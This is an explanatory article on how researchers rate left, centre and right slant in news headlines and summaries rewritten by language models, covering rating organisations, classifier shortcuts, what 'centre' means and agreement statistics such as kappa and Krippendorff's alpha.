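# Political bias in news rewritten by language models: left, centre and right ratings and how they are validated

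## What is being rated when a model rewrites the news?

Search engines, web browsers and newsrooms now use language models to rewrite headlines and condense articles, including those about politics. Researchers in communication studies and computer science check whether this rewriting tilts the news toward one political side. They usually place texts on a scale from left through centre to right. The meaning of the result depends a good deal on which texts they rate and on who or what rates them.

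A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, so a user can paste in an article and get back a new headline or three bullet points.

### Headlines, summaries and drafts

Headlines are the shortest texts that models rewrite, and Google has tried rewriting them in two products. In March 2026 the technology site The Verge reported that Google Search was altering its headlines. *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, gives the example of "Microsoft is rebranding Copilot in the most Microsoft way possible", which became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again". Google told the magazine that this was a small experiment in matching titles to what people search for, that a language model wrote the new headline from text on the article's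 page, and that the company had no plans to roll the feature out.

Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) reported in January that, after a trial in late 2025, Google would keep putting AI-generated headlines on "trending topic" stories in Discover, the personalised feed in its smartphone app. Google says these are titles for topics. But they look like headlines, as CJR points out, and often link to a single story.

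Most of the published examples concern gadgets, but they give a fair idea of what can happen to a political story. According to The Decoder, a report that one AMD graphics card had outsold a whole Nvidia series at one German retailer became "AMD GPU tops Nvidia". Every word of the new version has some basis in the original, but it omits the qualification that made the claim true. In an example that does involve government policy, Discover promoted a PCMag article under the headline "US reverses foreign drone ban" when the article had reported the opposite.

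Summaries are the second kind of rewriting. Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser can all summarize the news page a reader has open, and Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited all three in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. Google vice presidents Stein and Zaidi (2025), in *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships*, also announced a test of AI-powered article overviews on the Google News pages of participating publications, intended to give people more context before they click through. The first partners included The Guardian, The Washington Post and The Washington Examiner, which together cover a wide range of political views. By October 2026 the pilot had grown to 400 publications, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026).

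NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025) described an in-house trial of "at a glance" bullet-point summaries for longer articles. Journalists use a single approved prompt and review and edit every output before publication. Unlike a browser summary, which goes straight from the model to the reader, a BBC summary is the work of both a model and an editor, so a rating of the published text cannot separate their effects on slant.

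The third kind is the newsroom draft. The BBC's other trial, Style Assist, uses a model to rewrite reports from a partner service, the Local Democracy Reporting Service, in BBC house style. Cleveland.com goes further with an "AI rewrite desk", where a specialist has used an in-house version of ChatGPT since January 2026 to turn reporters' material into finished articles, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). The specialist and the reporter then both check the result, especially the quotations, which the model gets wrong most often. Most of these stories carry only the reporter's byline.

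The Los Angeles Times uses AI for the related task of rating political viewpoint. Its "Insights" feature, launched on 3 March 2025, identifies where the views in a piece may fall on the political spectrum, summarises the piece and sets out differing views, all without the involvement of editorial staff, according to the newspaper's own page. Readers see labels such as "center left" or "center right" (Deseret News, 2025). Insights covers only commentary, according to Click2Houston (2025), although some people had wondered whether the "bias meter" that the paper's owner, Patrick Soon-Shiong, described before the launch would also cover news reports.

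### Three headlines about one budget

An invented example helps to pin down what such labels are about. Suppose a government lowers its welfare budget by 4 per cent, and three newspapers report it:

- "Government slashes support for poor families"
- "Government reins in welfare bill"
- "Government cuts welfare spending by 4%"

All three headlines report the same event, and none contains a falsehood, but most readers would still place the first on the left and the second on the right. "Slashes" suggests violence and haste, while "reins in" implies that spending had been out of control. The nouns matter as much as the verbs. "Support for poor families" draws attention to the people who lose money, and "bill" draws attention to the taxpayer. The third headline has a plain verb and a number, and a rater would probably call it centre, the middle category of the scale, which is not quite the same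 as neutral. That rating is open to argument, because four per cent sounds small and the same cut in pounds per household might not.

Slant is the degree to which a text's wording, emphasis or selection favours one political side. Framing is one source of slant, in which the writer presents the same facts so that one interpretation stands out. *When AI Rewrites the News* (Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from political communication research between two kinds of frame. An equivalency frame puts the same facts in more positive or more negative terms, such as "reins in" or "slashes". An emphasis frame changes which considerations seem important, as when a headline mentions poor families or the cost to the public. Rewriting can change either kind of frame, and a model told to avoid loaded verbs might well leave the emphasis unchanged.

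Slant also differs from sentiment, the emotional tone of the language. Khatiwada and colleagues observe that a report on a protest can be negative in tone and still support the protesters. A text with a neutral tone can also be partisan. "Welfare fraud soars" (also invented) is as negative as "Government slashes support for poor families" but leans the other way. A tool that measures only how negative a text is will not detect which side it favours.

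A rater who sees only the headline lacks much of the information needed to judge slant. In the invented case, prices may have risen by 5 per cent over the same year, making the real cut more than twice as deep as the figure suggests. Or the budget may have grown by a fifth the year before. An article that leaves out either fact favours one side, but the rater cannot tell this from the headline. Reading the full article helps only if the rater already knows what is missing. Slant in the choice of stories is even harder to detect. A newspaper that runs a welfare story every day and never covers tax evasion has a slant, even if each of its headlines reads like the third one.

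### What one number can hold

Left, centre and right form an ordinal scale, which means the categories have an order but nobody knows whether they are equally spaced. Some researchers use more categories. Xia and colleagues use a scale from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right) to rate what they call ideological bias, the slant a text conveys through framing, tone or evaluative language. The numbers show only the order of the categories, so the step from −2 to −1 may cover more or less slant than the step from −1 to 0. A count of how many articles moved toward the centre is therefore easier to interpret than a statement that summaries moved "half a point on average".

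A single left–right scale also combines different kinds of partisan rhetoric. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyse more than 400,000 news episodes broadcast by six American stations between 2013 and 2025. Eight linguistic features accounted for 73% of the variation in partisanship, and the stations combined them differently. MSNBC and CNN attacked Republicans more than they reinforced Democratic positions, while Fox News reinforced Republican viewpoints much more than it attacked Democratic ones.

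The study concerns television, but it is directly relevant to rewriting. A model that softened attacks and left praise alone would remove more slant from an MSNBC transcript than from a Fox transcript, because the two sides express their partisanship differently. A researcher with only the left–right scores might conclude that the model favours the right, even though it need not have any political preference to produce this result.

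### The outlet, the text and the change

Studies of slant rate three different things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An outlet label describes a whole news organisation. AllSides, a company that rates the political lean of American media, labels the Los Angeles Times "Lean Left". (AllSides discloses that it worked with the paper from November 2024 to February 2025, just before Insights appeared.) A text label describes a single headline, article or summary. When Insights labels one column in the same paper "center right", it does not contradict AllSides, because a left-leaning paper can print a conservative columnist. A researcher who gives every article its outlet's label will misclassify that column as left, along with a politically neutral report on a bus timetable.

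A more basic limitation is that outlet labels can't be used to measure how a model changed an article. The Los Angeles Times remains "Lean Left" however a browser rewrites one of its articles.

A text label on the rewritten version reflects both the original article's slant and the model's changes, so it only appears to solve this problem. The table reuses the invented headlines and adds a fourth.

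| Original headline | Label | Model's version | Label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government slashes support for poor families | left | Government cuts welfare spending by 4% | centre | one step right |
| Government reins in welfare bill | right | Government cuts welfare spending by 4% | centre | one step left |
| Government slashes support for poor families | left | Government slashes aid to the poor | left | none |

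Only the change between original and rewrite isolates the model's contribution. Someone who rated only the model's versions would pass the first two and suspect the third of left-wing bias, even though the first two are identical outputs that moved the news in opposite directions and the third is the only case where the model added no slant of its own. Whether a change is welcome depends on the goal. The third row succeeds as faithful rewriting, which keeps the facts and slant of the original, but fails as neutral rewriting, which is meant to remove the slant.

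Xia and colleagues build their browser audit around this idea. They analyse each article and its summary as a pair, using the same tool to rate both. If the tool rates everything slightly too far left, the error will largely cancel when they compare the two ratings. But the tool could also treat the two kinds of text differently. If, for instance, it rates AI summaries as more balanced because their prose is typically flat and orderly, some of the measured movement toward the centre will come from the tool.

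The scale is also coarse. A model could change "slashes" to "cuts" but keep "support for poor families", and the article would be softer but still rated left. Raters can also miss omissions. Some of the rewritten articles that Khatiwada and colleagues used in an experiment had lost quotations from the original, though the researchers had not set out to remove any. A rater who reads both versions side by side can notice that one party's spokesman has disappeared, but one who scores each version separately will notice only if the loss changes the overall impression.

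A browser's output depends on the company's hidden instructions as well as on the underlying model, so even a clean measurement of the change describes a product more than a model. Xia and colleagues therefore present their results as findings about each browser-and-model system during the weeks when they collected the summaries.

A researcher needs both the original and the rewritten text to measure a change. Google does not disclose when it has rewritten a headline, according to Search Engine Journal, so publishers have to look up their own stories by hand to find out. At Cleveland.com, the model may work from a reporter's notes, a press release or a meeting transcript, so there is no earlier article to compare with the published one. An outsider can rate the slant of the finished story but cannot tell how much of it came from the model, the reporter or the press office.

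### Would another rater agree, and would both be right?

Ratings are reliable to the extent that repeated or independent ratings of the same text agree. Suppose one person rates "Government cuts welfare spending by 4%" as centre, and another rates it as right because the small percentage plays down the harm. If such disagreements are common, a one-step shift between an article and its summary may reflect only inconsistent rating. The same problem arises when a language model assigns the labels and gives different answers to the same question.

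A rating is valid to the extent that it measures the slant it is said to measure. Agreement does not guarantee validity. A rater that marks every text centre will agree with itself perfectly and detect no slant. Less obviously, a rater might respond to the topic instead of its treatment. If it has learned that articles about poverty tend to come from left-leaning outlets, it might label all three welfare headlines left. Its labels would be consistent, and often correct on a large collection of real articles, but useless for judging a rewrite, which changes the wording and keeps the topic.

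The Insights labels describe the views a columnist expresses, which differ from slant in the wording of a news report, so a tool that rates columns well might rate news reports badly. The paper's explanation of the feature gives no error rate for either task. Researchers test validity by comparing a rater's labels with reference labels from another source, but whoever supplied those also had to decide what counts as left, centre and right.

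## Where do the labels come from, and is centre the same as neutral?

Researchers who study slant usually borrow labels from organisations that rate news outlets for the public, rather than label thousands of articles themselves. Three of the best-known American organisations differ in what they rate, who does the rating and what they mean by the middle of the scale.

### Three rating organisations

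AllSides aims to capture the average judgement of all Americans. For an editorial review, six to nine trained reviewers from the left, centre and right go through an outlet's homepage, headlines, photographs and articles, sometimes as far back as six months. They look for slanted wording, sensationalism and a one-sided choice of stories, and they discuss what they find. Each reviewer then rates the outlet from −6 (furthest left) to +6 (furthest right), and AllSides takes a weighted average. The panel can override that average only if everyone present agrees on the new number.

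The other main method is a blind survey, in which members of the public read an outlet's headlines and articles without its name or logo and rate its slant. AllSides averages the ratings within each political group and then across the groups. Raw votes would be misleading, because liberal readers may see an outlet that shares their views as centre when the country as a whole would call it left. In February 2026 AllSides added a version of the editorial review in which the trained reviewers rate content independently, with less reliance on panel discussion.

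For some outlets, only one reviewer makes the first judgement, which AllSides describes as its lowest level of analysis. AllSides publishes a confidence level with each rating, so researchers can leave out those with low confidence.

Ad Fontes Media, which the former patent lawyer Vanessa Otero founded in 2018, starts by rating individual articles. *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, by Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues, describes a process in which at least three analysts rate each article, with equal numbers from the left, centre and right. They usually meet on a video call. Each analyst reads the article alone and scores its bias from −42 to +42, based on the political positions it advocates, the words it uses for issues and opponents, and what it covers or omits. They score reliability on a separate scale. If the scores are within eight points of each other on both scales, the company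 averages them. If they are further apart, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If they still disagree, the article goes to a second panel.

The discussion probably catches things that one analyst missed. But it also means the final scores aren't independent, so close agreement among them is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

An outlet's overall score is a weighted average of its article scores, in which the most slanted articles count for more. The exact formula is secret. Otero and colleagues explain that The New York Times falls left of the middle and The Wall Street Journal falls right of it largely because of their opinion sections. Applying those outlet labels to the two papers' news reports will therefore overstate the slant of many of them.

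The third organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, gives most weight to ideology. Its reviewers read at least ten headlines and five news stories and score the outlet from −10 to +10 in four categories, under rules in its *Methodology* that apply to every outlet reviewed since January 2025. The economic system the outlet promotes and its social values each make up 35 per cent of the total, while balance in straight news reporting and bias in editorials and opinion pieces make up 15 per cent each.

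Under these weights, an outlet could publish news that exclusively promotes left-leaning perspectives and still fall in the "Least Biased" band. It would score −10 on news reporting, but if it scored 0 on economics, social values and editorials, its total would be −1.5. Real outlets are unlikely to have that profile, but the overall label depends very little on how an outlet writes its news stories, which is the part that a rewriting model changes.

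Older labels from the same organisation appear to rest on a different procedure. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that rated editorial bias across 16 policy areas, including abortion, taxes and voter identification. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Left vs. Right Bias*, a guide last updated in 2021, lists the left and right positions. In that guide, for example, the left opposes voter identification laws as a burden on poorer voters, and the right supports them as a protection against fraud. But an outlet can hold either view and still report on such a bill in plain language.

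The middle band covers about a sixth of the AllSides scale, a seventh of the Ad Fontes scale and a fifth of the Media Bias/Fact Check scale, so an outlet with a mild lean could be rated centre on one scale but not on another. Researchers often merge the finer categories. Mujahid and colleagues, for example, follow earlier studies in reducing a seven-point scale to left, centre and right.

All three organisations also define the centre relative to American politics. Otero and colleagues define their categories by the policy positions of current elected officials, including the median leaders of the two main parties. If both parties moved to the right, the same article would be rated further left.

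### How the ratings became research data

*We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) presents a dataset built from AllSides, a website that shows left, centre and right coverage of the same event side by side. The dataset contains 34,737 articles from 73 outlets on 109 topics, with 34.6 per cent labelled left, 28.1 per cent centre and 37.3 per cent right.

In most earlier datasets, each article had its outlet's label, a shortcut called distant supervision. Baly and colleagues point to a 2019 competition on detecting extremely partisan news as a warning against this. Its organisers supplied 754,000 articles with outlet labels and 1,273 that people had labelled individually. The top systems did best when trained only on the individually labelled articles.

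The new dataset was supposed to avoid the shortcut by using labels for the articles themselves. It is not entirely clear how AllSides produced those labels. Baly and colleagues attribute them to a process that includes blind surveys, editorial reviews and community feedback, but AllSides describes methods with those names as ways of rating outlets and writers. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, instead describes a team of in-house experts who label individual articles through several rounds of review.

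Whichever account is right, the article labels add little to the outlet labels, because only 1,080 articles (3.11 per cent) have a label that differs from their outlet's. For the other 97 per cent, nobody outside AllSides can tell whether the article was rated separately or given its outlet's label.

Independent readings of single articles would probably produce more exceptions. Ad Fontes analysts found little bias in most of the Wall Street Journal articles they rated, according to Poynter (2023), but a few strongly right-wing pieces pulled the paper's average to the right. AllSides editors choose articles to represent each side of a story and may pass over untypical ones, which could explain the close match in the AllSides data.

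### Learning the newspaper instead of the slant

If nearly every article shares its outlet's label, a program can predict the label without detecting any slant. It can recognise a newspaper by habits such as how the paper introduces quotations or how long its paragraphs run, and then give the article that newspaper's label.

Baly and colleagues tested for this with BERT, an early language model that researchers can train to sort texts into categories. They removed the names of authors and outlets from the articles and set aside 1,200 for testing, 100 from each of 12 outlets. BERT labelled 79.83 per cent of the test articles correctly when its training data included other articles from those outlets, but only 36.75 per cent when it included none, which is worse than giving every article the same label. In a separate experiment, BERT correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published an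 article 80.12 per cent of the time.

The researchers then tried to make BERT ignore the outlet. Their more successful method used sets of three articles on the same topic. The first article, the anchor, came with a second that had the same political label but a different outlet, and a third that had the same outlet but a different label. BERT turns each article into a list of numbers, so it is possible to calculate a distance D between any two articles. Training reduced this quantity:

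max(D(anchor, same label) − D(anchor, same outlet) + ε, 0)

The loss reaches zero once the article with the same label is closer to the anchor than the article from the same outlet is, by at least a small margin ε. Articles with similar politics therefore end up near each other, whoever published them.

The table gives the accuracy of each approach on the same 1,200 articles.

| What the prediction used | Test outlets in the training data? | Correct labels |
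|---|---|---|
| The most common label every time | – | 41.67% |
| Article text | no | 36.75% |
| Article text, after training on sets of three | no | 51.41% |
| Profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers, with no article text | no | 62.69% |
| Follower profiles and article text, after training on sets of three | no | 72.00% |
| Article text | yes | 79.83% |

The training on sets of three helped a good deal but still left almost half the articles mislabelled. A program did better without the article text, using the way an outlet's followers described themselves on Twitter. We would expect this if most of the labels really describe outlets.

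This is a serious problem for using such a classifier on rewritten news. A language model's summary has the model's style, which no outlet in the training data shares, so the classifier faces much the same problem as BERT did with the 12 unfamiliar outlets. Worse, rewriting removes the original outlet's writing habits, so the predicted label could change even if the slant stayed the same.

A current language model that follows written rating instructions needs no training on these labels, so it avoids this source of error. It may still have learned an outlet's reputation and be able to recognise its style. Chatterjee notes that human raters have the same weakness, because they bring expectations about an outlet to the article.

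### What a centre label can mean

Users of the AllSides labels disagree about what "centre" means. Baly and colleagues say that their centre class holds articles biased towards a centrist ideology, not articles that lack political bias. AllSides gives the label to outlets that either show little political bias or publish a balance of left and right articles. *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) uses several rating prompts for GPT models that define centre much as AllSides does, without mentioning centrist ideology. A model that follows those prompts could therefore disagree with a label in Baly and colleagues' 2020 dataset because the definitions differ, even if it reads the article correctly.

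A whole outlet's centre rating can be an average of left and right views. AllSides' *A "Center" Media Bias Rating Doesn't Mean Neutral* (2019) gives the example of a commentator who supports both gun ownership and universal healthcare, and who may be rated centre without holding a moderate view on either. Ad Fontes Media's *What Does it Mean if a Source has a ‘Middle/Balanced’ Bias?* adds the National Enquirer, which is rated in the middle because celebrity gossip is mostly not political.

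A political text can be centre because it has no slant, because it represents both sides or because it takes a moderate position. These traits often occur together in ordinary news reports, but in harder cases a text can have one without the others.

An article with false balance can count as centre and still favour one side. Suppose the official accounts show that welfare spending fell by 4 per cent, the minister insists that it rose, and an article gives three paragraphs to each claim without saying which is right. The article is centre in the sense that it represents both sides, but it helps the minister because it leaves readers unsure about something the accounts settle. Otero and colleagues can record this problem on their second scale, reliability, where balanced content may score low while its bias score stays in the middle. A scale with only left, centre and right cannot record it.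 A model told to "include both sides" could create the problem by adding the minister's denial, as an equal alternative, to an article that stated the figure as fact.

A hypothetical editorial headlined "Cut welfare by 2 per cent, not 4" calls the government heartless and the opposition reckless. Its position is moderate and fits the 2020 dataset's description of centre exactly, yet it campaigns for a policy in loaded language and mentions other views only to dismiss them. It has a slant if the centre counts as a side, as it clearly does in a country where a centre party is campaigning for the 2 per cent cut. A rater could reasonably label both a faithful summary, which would keep the advocacy, and a neutral one, which would remove it, as centre.

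The hardest case is a plain report of a fact that embarrasses one party. *NeuS* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2022) reprints three headlines about President Trump's decision to withhold military aid from Ukraine. The centre outlet's headline was "Trump Put Hold on Military Aid Ahead of Phone Call With Ukraine's President", and the left outlet's was very similar. The right outlet's headline gave the administration's explanation that concerns about corruption had stalled the aid, and its complaint about a media "frenzy".

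The centre headline has no loaded words, but it does not represent both sides, and mentioning the phone call suggests a connection. Readers who see the timing as the news will call the headline neutral, while those who see it as an insinuation will place it on the left. Better wording can't resolve this disagreement because it is about what matters in the story.

There is some evidence that an article's tone towards politicians and parties affects how raters label it. Chatterjee estimated this effect using 9,830 AllSides articles. Labels moved to the right when the tone was more positive towards Trump or the Republican Party, and to the left when it was more positive towards Barack Obama, Hillary Clinton or the Democratic Party. This held for labels from both human experts and language models. The data are observational and a language model supplied the tone scores, so the study doesn't show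 how an expert would label a plainly worded report of bad news. But if raters do tend to see bad news about Republicans as left-wing, a rewriting model can get more centre labels by making embarrassing facts vague.

### The case against neutral wording

Some researchers doubt that any wording is neutral. In *Fair or Framed?*, a study of news articles written by language models, Yoo and Shin (2025) count neutral as a class of political bias, alongside left and right. They cite the media scholar Robert Entman (2007) for the argument that framing can conceal and reinforce power relationships. On this view, reporting that looks neutral may contain a "both-sides" framing that serves particular interests.

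Even the plainest of the welfare headlines gives the cut as a percentage of the budget, which is how a finance ministry sees it. A newsroom that always takes its figures and terms from official documents will tend to describe policies from the policymakers' point of view, even if nobody there intends to help the government.

Yoo and Shin don't fully apply this argument. They treat the small number of neutral articles as a failing of the models they tested, and are disappointed that larger models were no more neutral. In both cases, they assume that a neutral article is better than a left or right one.

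The usual reply is that perfect neutrality is out of reach but still a useful goal. Otero and colleagues avoid the words "neutral" and "unbiased" for their middle category because they think all content has some bias. But Ad Fontes Media also argues that people should try to be objective even if they cannot be perfectly so. Lee and colleagues likewise aim for a summary that draws on reports from different political sides, rather than a definitive neutral article.

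This reply works because people can compare two texts without knowing what a perfectly neutral one would look like. "Cuts" is less loaded than "slashes", even if some other verb would be better than both. Lee and colleagues used such comparisons to check an automatic measure of framing bias. They showed people 50 pairs of summaries, each pair about one event, and asked which summary was more biased. The majority choice matched the automatic measure 80 per cent of the time. All the annotators came from outside the United States and considered themselves unbiased towards its parties. That should reduce partisan loyalty, but outsiders may also miss phrases that Americans would recognise as partisan.

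Comparing a summary with its article can miss a slant that both share. If both express the welfare cut as a percentage, neither will look worse than the other, and the official point of view goes unnoticed. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that a summary is neutral, but much weaker against the claim that it has less slant than the article it came from.

### Keeping slant or removing it

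Even if a model can reduce slant, it is not clear that it should, because making a slanted article more neutral also makes the rewrite less faithful to the original. A rewrite can be fully faithful and neutral only when the original has no slant.

*NeuS* is an early attempt at neutral rewriting. Lee and colleagues collected 3,564 sets of articles from AllSides, each with a left, a centre and a right report of the same event. AllSides had published a short expert summary of each event, and the researchers trained models to produce that summary from the three articles. "Neutral" therefore meant, in practice, close to what an AllSides writer would say. The best model wrote a neutral headline first and used it to guide the rest of the summary, because the researchers had noticed that an article's headline is a good indicator of its framing.

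Their automatic measure excludes any word that also appears in the AllSides summary, then adds up the emotional intensity of the remaining words that have strongly positive or negative associations. The source articles scored 10.40, an ordinary summariser 3.32 and the new model 2.53. The source articles' score isn't a fair baseline, because three full articles contain far more words to add up than one short summary. The comparison between the two summarisers is more informative, and it shows a modest improvement.

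One model trained on the neutral summaries copied a sentence from a right-wing article that called the Russia investigation "a waste of time and taxpayer money". Other summarisers added new slant, including one that made up a quotation in which Trump attacked the "fake news media". Lee and colleagues concluded that invented content can be politically biased as well as false, and recommended that readers always get a neutral summary together with its sources.

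P3Sum (2024) had the opposite goal, which was for a summary to preserve the political perspective of the article's author. By that standard, a neutral summary of a partisan article is a mistake.

Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025), in *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, studied what happens when a newspaper uses a language model to make its articles more engaging but wants to keep its editorial line. They used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite articles from a collection of 13,508 published by The New York Times. The more engaging versions were also more polarising on average, so a mildly left-leaning article could become a strongly left-leaning one.

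Cheng and colleagues then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 to make articles more engaging while keeping their slant at the level the publisher prefers. The new model's versions were more engaging than the originals without being significantly more polarising. The publisher can also change the weight on each goal, and putting more weight on limiting polarisation produces articles that are less slanted but also less engaging. The same method can therefore serve a publisher that wants to keep its slant or one that wants to reduce it.

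Neutrality remains a popular goal for tools that serve readers directly. The title of Xia and colleagues' browser audit presents reduced political bias, along with accuracy, as a point in the browsers' favour. But a publisher such as the Washington Examiner, one of the first partners in Google's test of article overviews, could fairly complain if an overview on its own page removed the conservative emphasis its editors had chosen.

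Attribution can sometimes satisfy both sides. The sentence "The editorial argues that the cut punishes poor families" reports the writer's view without endorsing it. This works for opinion pieces because they state their opinions. It is much harder with a news report whose slant lies in one verb or a missing quotation, because there is no stated opinion to attribute.

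## How far do people agree on whether a text leans left or right?

Researchers check a model's ratings against labels assigned by people, so it matters how often two people give the same text the same label. Published figures range from little better than chance to close agreement. Some of that variation comes from differences in the texts and raters, but a surprising amount comes from the choice of statistic, because the common ones can give very different figures for the same set of labels.

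### Four statistics for 100 headlines

Suppose two raters label the same 100 headlines without consulting each other. Both use left 10 times, centre 80 times and right 10 times, and their labels line up like this:

| | Rater B: left | Rater B: centre | Rater B: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: left | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Rater A: centre | 6 | 68 | 6 | 80 |
| Rater A: right | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
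| Total | 10 | 80 | 10 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of texts that both raters give the same label. Here that is 4 + 68 + 4 out of 100, or 76 per cent.

The trouble is that two raters who never read the headlines would also agree quite often. If each handed out the same 10, 80 and 10 labels at random, both would say centre for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of the headlines, and they would match on left for another 1 per cent and on right for 1 per cent more. Chance alone therefore gives 66 per cent. Cohen's kappa expresses how far the raters got beyond chance as a share of how far they could have got:

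kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.76 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) = 0.29

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious, which does not suit an ordinal scale. When one rater says left and the other says centre, they disagree about whether the text leans far enough to count, but when one says left and the other says right, they disagree about which side it favours, and a researcher cannot tell from their ratings which way a model moved the headline. *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025), a study of contradictions in political statements, similarly uses an ordinal statistic because mistaking a surface contradiction for a factual inconsistency should count as a smaller error than mistaking it for no contradiction.

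Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a weight that depends on how far apart the two labels are:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / chance weighted disagreement)

A left–centre or centre–right disagreement counts 1 with either linear or quadratic weights. A left–right disagreement counts 2 with linear weights and 4 with quadratic ones. In the example, 24 per cent of the headlines have neighbouring labels and none have a left–right disagreement, so the observed weighted disagreement is 0.24 in both cases. By chance, 32 per cent would have neighbouring labels and 2 per cent would have a left–right disagreement, so the expected weighted disagreement is 0.32 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.36 with linear weights and 0.32 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.40 with quadratic ones. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.24/0.36 = 0.33 with linear weights and 1 − 0.24/0.40 = 0.40 with quadratic ones.

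Krippendorff's alpha has the same form:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same text. D_e is the average disagreement between any two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha works with any number of raters, even when each rater sees only some of the texts, so it is convenient for studies with hundreds of participants.

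The researcher chooses a measure of distance to suit the scale. The ordinal version of alpha does not assume that the categories are equally spaced. To find the distance between two categories, it counts all the labels in the pool that lie between them, adds half the labels in each of the two, and squares the total. The example has 200 labels in the pool: 20 left, 160 centre and 20 right. Before squaring, left is 10 + 80 = 90 away from centre and 10 + 160 + 10 = 180 away from right. After squaring, a disagreement between left and right counts four times as much as one between centre and either side, just as with quadratic weights, and ordinal alpha also comes to 0.40.

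### What the crowded centre does

The next table compares the example with two variations. In the first, the raters use each label as often as in the example and again match on 76 headlines, but 4 of their 24 disagreements are left–right clashes. In the second, the raters have no such clashes, but both use each label a third of the time.

| | Crowded centre, no clashes | Crowded centre, 4 clashes | Labels evenly spread, no clashes |
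|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Linear-weighted kappa | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

Percentage agreement and plain kappa don't reflect the clashes, but four headlines lower quadratic-weighted kappa from 0.40 to 0.10. A few cases can have this much effect when most labels are the same.

When most ratings are centre, percentage agreement is high but kappa is low, because kappa corrects for chance and two raters who mostly choose centre will mostly match by chance. When the labels are evenly spread, chance agreement is only 33 per cent, so the same 76 per cent agreement gives a higher kappa. The weighted figures are affected in the same way, since having no clashes raises them more when chance would produce 22 clashes than when it would produce only two.

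Percentage agreement can rise even when one rater ignores the texts. If rater B rated every text "centre", agreement with rater A would rise from 76 to 80 per cent, while kappa, weighted or not, would drop to zero.

Kappa and the 76 per cent figure are both valid, but they measure different things. Someone interested in slanted headlines might do better to count them directly. At least one of the two raters called 16 headlines left, and both chose left for 4 of those.

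High overall agreement can hide disagreement about which sentences are biased. In *Predicting Sentence-Level Factuality of News and Bias of Media Outlets* (2023), a linguist and a computer scientist labelled 6,191 sentences from news articles as factual, biased or quotes, with a high kappa of 0.82. The linguist marked 546 sentences as biased and the computer scientist marked 294, but they agreed on only 261, or 45 per cent of the sentences that either of them marked as biased. The high kappa came mostly from factual sentences and quotes, which are easier to recognise.

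### How much depends on the definition

Raters may also disagree because they define bias differently. Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* by giving people different definitions of the same kind of bias.

In one study, 354 people in the United States each saw six news articles from a pool of 300 that covered left, centre and right outlets. For each article, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they agreed that it contained each of four kinds of bias: political, linguistic, gender and context. Context bias covers missing facts, lopsided use of sources and irrelevant emotional detail.

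For each category, Wessel and colleagues took three competing concepts from the research literature and wrote a short and a long definition of each, for a total of 24 definitions. For political bias, one concept was praise and blame for a party, another was covering one side's problems while neglecting similar problems on the other, and the third was interpretation, as when an article reports that a government "finally caved" on a fee rather than that it responded to public concerns. The long definitions added explanation and two more examples. Each participant saw only one definition per category, so nobody could compare them and guess the purpose of the study.

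To measure agreement, the researchers had two to four people rate some of the articles under the same definition. Alpha was 0.56 for political bias, compared with 0.18 for context bias, 0.17 for linguistic bias and 0.11 for gender bias. Across all four categories, two people's ratings of the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average.

So people seem to share some idea of political bias, and they agree on it much more than on biased language. The alpha of 0.56 may be partly due to the choice of articles, though. The pool included stories about science and the economy as well as politics, and raters can easily agree that an article with no politics in it has no political bias. Alpha rises when the texts differ a lot from one another, so a set of only political stories might well have scored lower.

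The choice of concept shifted the ratings in every category, most of all for linguistic bias. Participants saw the most linguistic bias when the definition was about loaded words and the least when it was about demeaning labels for people, a difference of 0.84 points between the averages on the six-point scale. For political bias, the largest gap was 0.19 points.

The length of the definition made little difference. Longer definitions raised the ratings for linguistic bias by about a quarter of a point and had no clear effect on the other three categories. Agreement was slightly better with the longer definitions, at 0.40 against 0.35. Researchers who want comparable ratings should therefore pay more attention to which concept they use than to how many examples they give.

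Wessel and colleagues also gave all 300 articles and 24 definitions to four language models. The table shows the largest gap between the average ratings under any two concepts, in points on the six-point scale.

| Rater | Political | Linguistic | Gender | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
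| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

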